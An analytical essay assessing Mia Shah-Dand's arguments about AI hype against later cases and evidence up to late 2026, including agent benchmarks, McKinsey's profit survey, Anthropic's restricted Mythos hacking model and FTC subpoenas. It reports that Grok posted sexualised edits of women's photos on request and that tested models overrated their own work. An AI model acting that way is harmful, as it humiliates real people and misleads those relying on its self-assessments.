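The planned conversation never took place. Shah-Dand wrote in Women in AI Ethics' *Fighting for OUR right to be heard* (2024), which she signed, that protesters had made dialogue impossible. She thanked the library staff for treating them with dignity and Clarke for staying to listen. But she objected to a man who claimed to speak for oppressed women while shouting down the women of colour in the audience. She asked readers not to argue over "whose oppression matters more". When she wrote about Hinton and extinction, she had been much less willing to accept that different concerns could matter at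 the same time.

Clarke's proposals would have been worth discussing because they deal with two different problems. According to the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2025), Clarke had introduced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act against malicious fakes and the REAL Political Ads Act to make AI-generated political advertising more transparent. The event was to cover requirements for marks such as digital watermarks on AI-generated images and video, and ways for victims to seek redress. A watermark helps a voter who might otherwise believe a fake speech, but it does little for a woman in a fake sexual image, who suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake. She needs the image taken down and someone to hold responsible.

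The deepfake case doesn't support the idea that talk of extinction crowded present harms out of politics. Clarke's bills did not become law, but in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, passed the Senate unanimously. Federal lawmakers did more about this harm than about extinction, perhaps because it had identifiable victims and few people would defend it.

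### Inflated claims and working products

Shah-Dand and her network tend to mention hype and AI's harms in the same sentence, as if hype led to the harms, which it sometimes does. An inflated claim is part of the cause if the harm would not have happened had everyone involved known exactly what the system could and couldn't do. Otherwise, the harm has some other explanation, such as a careless release or a missing law.

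In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv Technologies, an American company that sells AI-based security scanners, had falsely advertised that its scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. Schools had bought them in place of ordinary metal detectors. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past one of the scanners and stabbed another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and about half of its alarms were false. Evolv settled the case, agreed not to make unsupported claims about its products, and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

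A school that knew the scanner missed knives could have searched bags or bought something else. That might not have stopped the stabbing, but the false claim plausibly kept the school from taking a precaution. The advertising could harm the student even if he never believed it, because the school did. Library classes for the public, however good, therefore can't replace honest marketing and buyers who test what they buy.

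The sexualised images made with Grok in early 2026 are a separate case. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI and is built into his social network, X. From late December 2025, users replied to photographs of women by telling Grok to put the women in bikinis or underwear, and it posted the altered pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images from a total of 4.6 million to reach these figures. It did not separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented people, so the estimate does not show how many people were victims.

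X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and on 14 January said it would block Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. These steps restricted what the product allowed, which correcting people's beliefs could not have done. Grok produced the images its users asked for, so a better image generator would have made things worse for the women in the pictures. They would have been just as humiliated if xAI had never exaggerated anything.

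Hype may still have contributed indirectly. A company that raises money on grand promises is under pressure to release features quickly, and Shah-Dand had described the industry's obsession with speed in 2018. But companies also hurry when their rivals' products really are good. xAI had promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors and given its image generator a "spicy" mode. The link to hype would be more direct if the company had instead exaggerated Grok's safety and persuaded people that it could not be used this way.

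Someone taught only that AI is overrated will be badly prepared for a convincing fake. The network avoided this mistake by giving safety its own class, but its slogans about hype are much easier to remember than the distinction between a product that fails and one that works too well. Shah-Dand's DALL·E mini test doesn't fit either description neatly, because the model worked as advertised and still produced stereotypes.

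### Another account of how hype does damage

Alva Markelius, Connor Wright, Joahna Kuiper and colleagues (2024), in *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs*, give a fuller account of where hype comes from. They identify four mechanisms:

- People describe machines as if they were human.
- Self-proclaimed AI experts multiply.
- Companies and governments invest because they are afraid of missing out.
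- Sellers attach the term "AI" to too many things.

Shah-Dand and her network had already written similar things about most of this. She had objected to talk of sentience, the network had noticed the new ethicists, and her 2020 session with Dagmar Monett began with what counts as AI. The two sides also knew each other by at least the spring of 2024, when Women in AI Ethics published a career interview with Markelius. That doesn't show that either took the argument from the other, but their agreement may not be entirely independent.

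The fear of missing out is the most useful addition, because it explains how hype could hurt people who never hear it. Governments and companies spend on AI to avoid falling behind, the spending uses energy and other finite resources, and wealth shifts towards the firms that receive it. Markelius and colleagues count these among hype's harms, together with a loss to human intelligence. Shah-Dand similarly warns of a widening "AI divide", in which elite companies and universities hold most of the resources, though she says less about how it arises.

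A data centre uses as much electricity to run a useless service as a useful one. Hype is responsible only for the construction that would not have gone ahead on a realistic forecast, and measuring that share again requires accurate knowledge of how good the technology will turn out to be. The more the technology delivers of what was promised, the less of the harm is due to hype, even though the electricity use and the concentration of wealth remain.

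## Answers to the argument and how it stands against later evidence (2025 and 2026)

Shah-Dand has published little about hype since mid-2024, and no critic seems to have answered her by name. The existing replies address an argument she shares with better-known writers. In December 2025, the newest post on the Women in AI Ethics blog was still *Big Tech attracts top women in AI*, a first-person piece from July 2024 that doesn't mention hype. It summarises a Zeki Research study, which found that women were 23% of 133,000 scientists, engineers and researchers with work in leading AI conferences and journals.

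That figure complicates her complaint about the press. Women's share of the sources in the Spanish newspapers' AI stories was slightly higher, at 27%. A reporter who simply called the most prominent researchers would quote about as few women, without favouring men. The comparison is rough, because many people in those stories were executives or politicians and Zeki left out the experts from non-technical fields whom the network includes. Her critique gets more support from the study's finding that women get less recognition as their careers advance, although the quality of their research holds up.

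In an interview with DeepDive for the 2025 conference, Shah-Dand said that the popularity of generative AI had overshadowed discussion of AI ethics, and that AI tools had increased the risk of online violence against women. When the newsletter asked for three women worth listening to, she chose Gebru, Noble and the sociologist Alex Hanna. She suggested that everyone order Hanna's forthcoming book, *The AI Con*, "to demystify the hype around AI."

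### Critics who think "hype" is the wrong complaint

In *The AI Con* (2025), Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue, much as Shah-Dand does, that companies oversell AI to attract money and that other people get hurt when they rely on it. According to KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, they also treat AI boosterism and predictions of AI doom as two forms of the same thing.

Some of Bender and Hanna's examples fit the argument well, because they involve people who believed ChatGPT could do something it couldn't. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their book, describes a lawyer whom a court fined after he filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. It also describes a Texas professor who pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld the whole class's grades when it answered yes.

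Another example fits the argument less well. In August 2020, after the pandemic stopped British students from sitting their A-level exams, officials graded them with an algorithm that used, among other things, the results of earlier students at the same school. A strong student at a weak school could therefore get a lower grade because earlier students had done poorly. Officials wanted to keep grades from rising across the country, and the algorithm did roughly what they had designed it to do, so describing it honestly would not have made it fairer.

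Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* (2025), use cases like this to make a general objection. They accept that companies exaggerate and that someone has to correct false claims. But they define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, so calling a tool hype is a technical complaint. They argue that most of the damage comes from what powerful people use AI for, and that ending the hype would solve hardly any of the problems.

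They apply this to police face recognition, which misidentifies Black people more often than white people. They argue that even error-free face recognition would serve a racist system of policing and prisons. They also discuss "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to help cancel foreigners' visas over what they say. The software is bound to flag the wrong people, but if officials want more deportations and quieter critics, false alarms help with both, because nobody can tell whom the software will flag next.

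Blix and Glimmer's last case is wages. They agree with Bender and Hanna that claims about automating everyone's job are a form of advertising, but point out that the advertising is aimed at investors and employers, and that workers hear a threat. An employer can use that threat to hold down pay even if the tool can't do the job. A tool that does the job somewhat worse but much more cheaply can also take over the market, as flat-pack furniture did.

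The face-recognition case is persuasive because the problem it describes would remain even if the police had a perfect product. The visa case is weaker. Blix and Glimmer point to officials' refusal to correct two wrongful actions, the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil and the deportation of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, and infer that the errors were part of the agenda. Refusing to correct a mistake is bad, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the mistake to happen. Shah-Dand had the same difficulty when she wrote about "feigned concerns".

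Blix and Glimmer's argument about wages depends on hype more than they admit. A threat of replacement only frightens people who believe it, so a union that can show the tool failing has something to bargain with. It loses that leverage once a cheap tool does an acceptable job. How much debunking helps workers therefore depends on how good the tools are, which is the technical question Blix and Glimmer wanted to set aside.

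Shah-Dand already agrees with part of Blix and Glimmer's objection. She told DeepDive that technologies reflect "the values and priorities of those funding and building them". Her worry about online abuse also concerns tools that work, as Grok did. But in the same interview she called it unacceptable for software to be accurate for a dominant group and wrong for everyone else. Face recognition that was equally accurate for everyone would meet that standard, and the police could still use it to identify protesters.

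Her remedies leave a similar gap. She wants companies to hire women, investors to fund them, and nurses and teachers to have a say before technologists bring AI into hospitals and schools. Giving nurses and teachers a say would largely answer the objection if they could refuse the technology. A company could follow the rest of her advice and still sell its software for use in cancelling visas.

Bender and Hanna's partial answer is that people who can spot hype make better decisions about automation and are better placed to press for limits on how others use it. This works when the buyer has been fooled, like the schools that bought Evolv's scanners, but much less well when the buyer knows about the errors and doesn't mind them.

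### Who starts the exaggeration

Shah-Dand mostly blames executives and the press. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) traces much of the hype back to the people who research and develop AI. Their overstated results raise expectations among the media, funders and regulators, and those expectations then influence what researchers work on next. If that is right, reporters can't avoid hype just by interviewing academics instead of executives.

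Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, connects sensational stories with uncertainty about what a new technology will be able to do. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have planned the hype or even been dishonest. It fits the spring of 2023 better than the strategy of distraction that Shah-Dand described, because people who were sincerely unsure had plenty of reasons to say dramatic things.

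Some journalists tried to correct the record. MIT Technology Review responded to the doubts of 2025 with "Hype Correction", a package of articles meant to reset expectations, which became a finalist for a prize in AI reporting, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction*. Expectations of AI were too high that year, but they were soon too low.

### What AI agents can do and what companies earn from them

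In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues published "Remote Labor Index", a test built from real, paid freelance projects. They gave the projects to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent's work met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

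The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. A company that advertised its agents as a replacement for freelancers in October 2025 was greatly exaggerating, but a freelance designer who took the 2.5% score as a reason to stop worrying would have been wrong within about a year. We can infer very little about next year's AI from the fact that a claim about today's is false.

A score of 41.3% still means that a client who handed over ten projects would get about four acceptable results, and would have to check all ten to find them. Checking a logo takes seconds, but checking a financial model can take nearly as long as building one.

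Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder test in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026). It tested whether six models could do tasks from its own work to the standard it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came fairly close, averaging 82% when graded by hand, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

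The two results are compatible. A freelance project usually has a clear brief, and the agent only has to match one professional's work. Epoch's research tasks required judgement about what was worth finding out, and the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which makes it risky to leave the checking to them. But these tasks came from a single research organisation, and most office work differs from them.

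One of Epoch's results supports Shah-Dand's suspicion of marketing. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on its real work. A customer who compared only the benchmark scores in two product announcements would have missed that difference.

"The state of AI in 2026" (McKinsey, August 2026) measured AI's financial effect rather than its ability. The survey asked companies whether AI had affected their operating profit at all, and the share that reported an effect was flat at 37%. A tiny effect counts the same as a huge one, so gains among the 37% could have grown a great deal without changing the figure. Some gains also never show up as profit, because competition passes them on to customers as lower prices. The survey was published three months before Fable 5.2 came out.

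Most companies reported no effect on profit, even though the technology was improving very fast at the time. Anyone who had promised them quick returns was exaggerating, however good the models were. Reorganising a business around a capable model takes much longer than buying one, and vendors tend to leave that out of their sales pitches.

The sceptics' forecasts have also proved only partly right. In *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype* (September 2024), Tania Duarte, who founded the British AI literacy group We and AI, saw signs that the bubble was starting to burst, "or at least starting to leak". She cited disappointing adoption, poor returns for businesses and falling share prices. McKinsey's figure suggests she was right to be cautious about returns. Adoption has been gradual rather than feeble. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures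 in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). A reader who expected a deflating bubble would have been most wrong about what the models would be able to do two years later, which none of her evidence addressed.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, answered the talk of a bubble in *Beyond the AI hype – the FAQ* (2025) by pointing to falling costs. It cited OpenAI employee Dane Vahey's claim that the price of AI models had fallen by 99% in 18 months. Shah-Dand objects to this kind of reliance on a company's own staff for key numbers, although prices are easier to check than most company claims. When each attempt costs pennies, a business can also afford a tool that fails six times in ten, provided someone can spot the failures quickly. This makes Blix and Glimmer's comparison with furniture look better than it did in 2025.

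### Claude Mythos Preview and fear as marketing

In April 2026 Anthropic issued a warning that outsiders could at least partly check, unlike the warnings of extinction that Shah-Dand attacked in 2023. It gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. The organisations were to use the model to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Someone who shared Shah-Dand's view of such warnings could easily have taken this for a publicity stunt, since it combined a frightening announcement with a product most people couldn't use.

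Hacking with a model like this involves two main steps. The attacker has to find a mistake in a program that might let an intruder in, then build an attack that works, which is often much harder. A defender can repair the flaw as soon as they find it, but an attacker needs both steps.

In "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding them. The danger from exploitation was therefore not "imagined", the word Shah-Dand used in 2023, but the lead was modest. If the trend had continued, a model with the same ability would have arrived around November 2026, so the warning gave defenders some extra time to prepare for a threat they would soon have faced anyway.

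The Mythos announcement was probably also good advertising, and more likely to attract customers than talk of extinction. A bank that wants to protect its systems has good reason to want software that can break into them, because the software can show the bank what to repair.

None of that means the warning was hype. It promoted Mythos, but it went beyond the evidence only insofar as it led people to expect a big practical improvement in finding flaws. Shah-Dand's account barely allows for a warning that is both largely accurate and commercially useful, and such warnings may be common in cybersecurity.

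The restriction lasted two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model ("Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5"). The timing fits a sceptic's view that scarcity followed by a launch is an ordinary sales tactic, but it also fits the defenders' view that the delay gave the chosen organisations time to repair their software. The safeguards are somewhat better evidence of real concern because they made the product worse for some paying customers, though fear of lawsuits could also explain them.

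### What the warnings cost

A company that spreads alarm about its own technology can't control how other people use that alarm. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risks surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026).

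It is hard to see this as marketing for Anthropic. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company to accuse it, whereas Hinton left Google and went on praising it. The public reaction does, however, support Shah-Dand's complaint about authority. Critics outside the companies had been calling them irresponsible for years, but attention surged only after an insider resigned.

The same newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% while judging current models to be low-risk. This position is convenient for a company selling current models, but an honest person could also hold it if they believed that today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and that later ones might not be. Readers can't tell from the statement alone whether it is self-serving or sincere. It would be odd marketing, though, since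 most companies would not want a senior employee giving customers and politicians odds like that.

Regulators' interest is a more tangible burden. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (October 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios in "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe" (October 2026).

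The warnings didn't cause all of these setbacks. The investigation began in the summer, so Coxon's resignation probably didn't prompt it, and the agency seems to have been more interested in what the companies' systems had done than in what their executives had predicted. The setbacks also don't prove that the warnings were sincere, because a publicity campaign can backfire. But the Mythos publicity helped sell one product for a few months, while an investigation can force changes to everything a company makes, so an executive who was frightening the public purely for profit would have good reason to stop.

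The subpoenas also count against Shah-Dand's claim that frightening talk moves legal liability from the makers to their machines, because the commission sent them to the companies. The companies may still escape liability, since a subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. But investigators can compel a company to hand over records it would never show an outside researcher. Shah-Dand's proposal to fund independent critics had not solved this problem of access.
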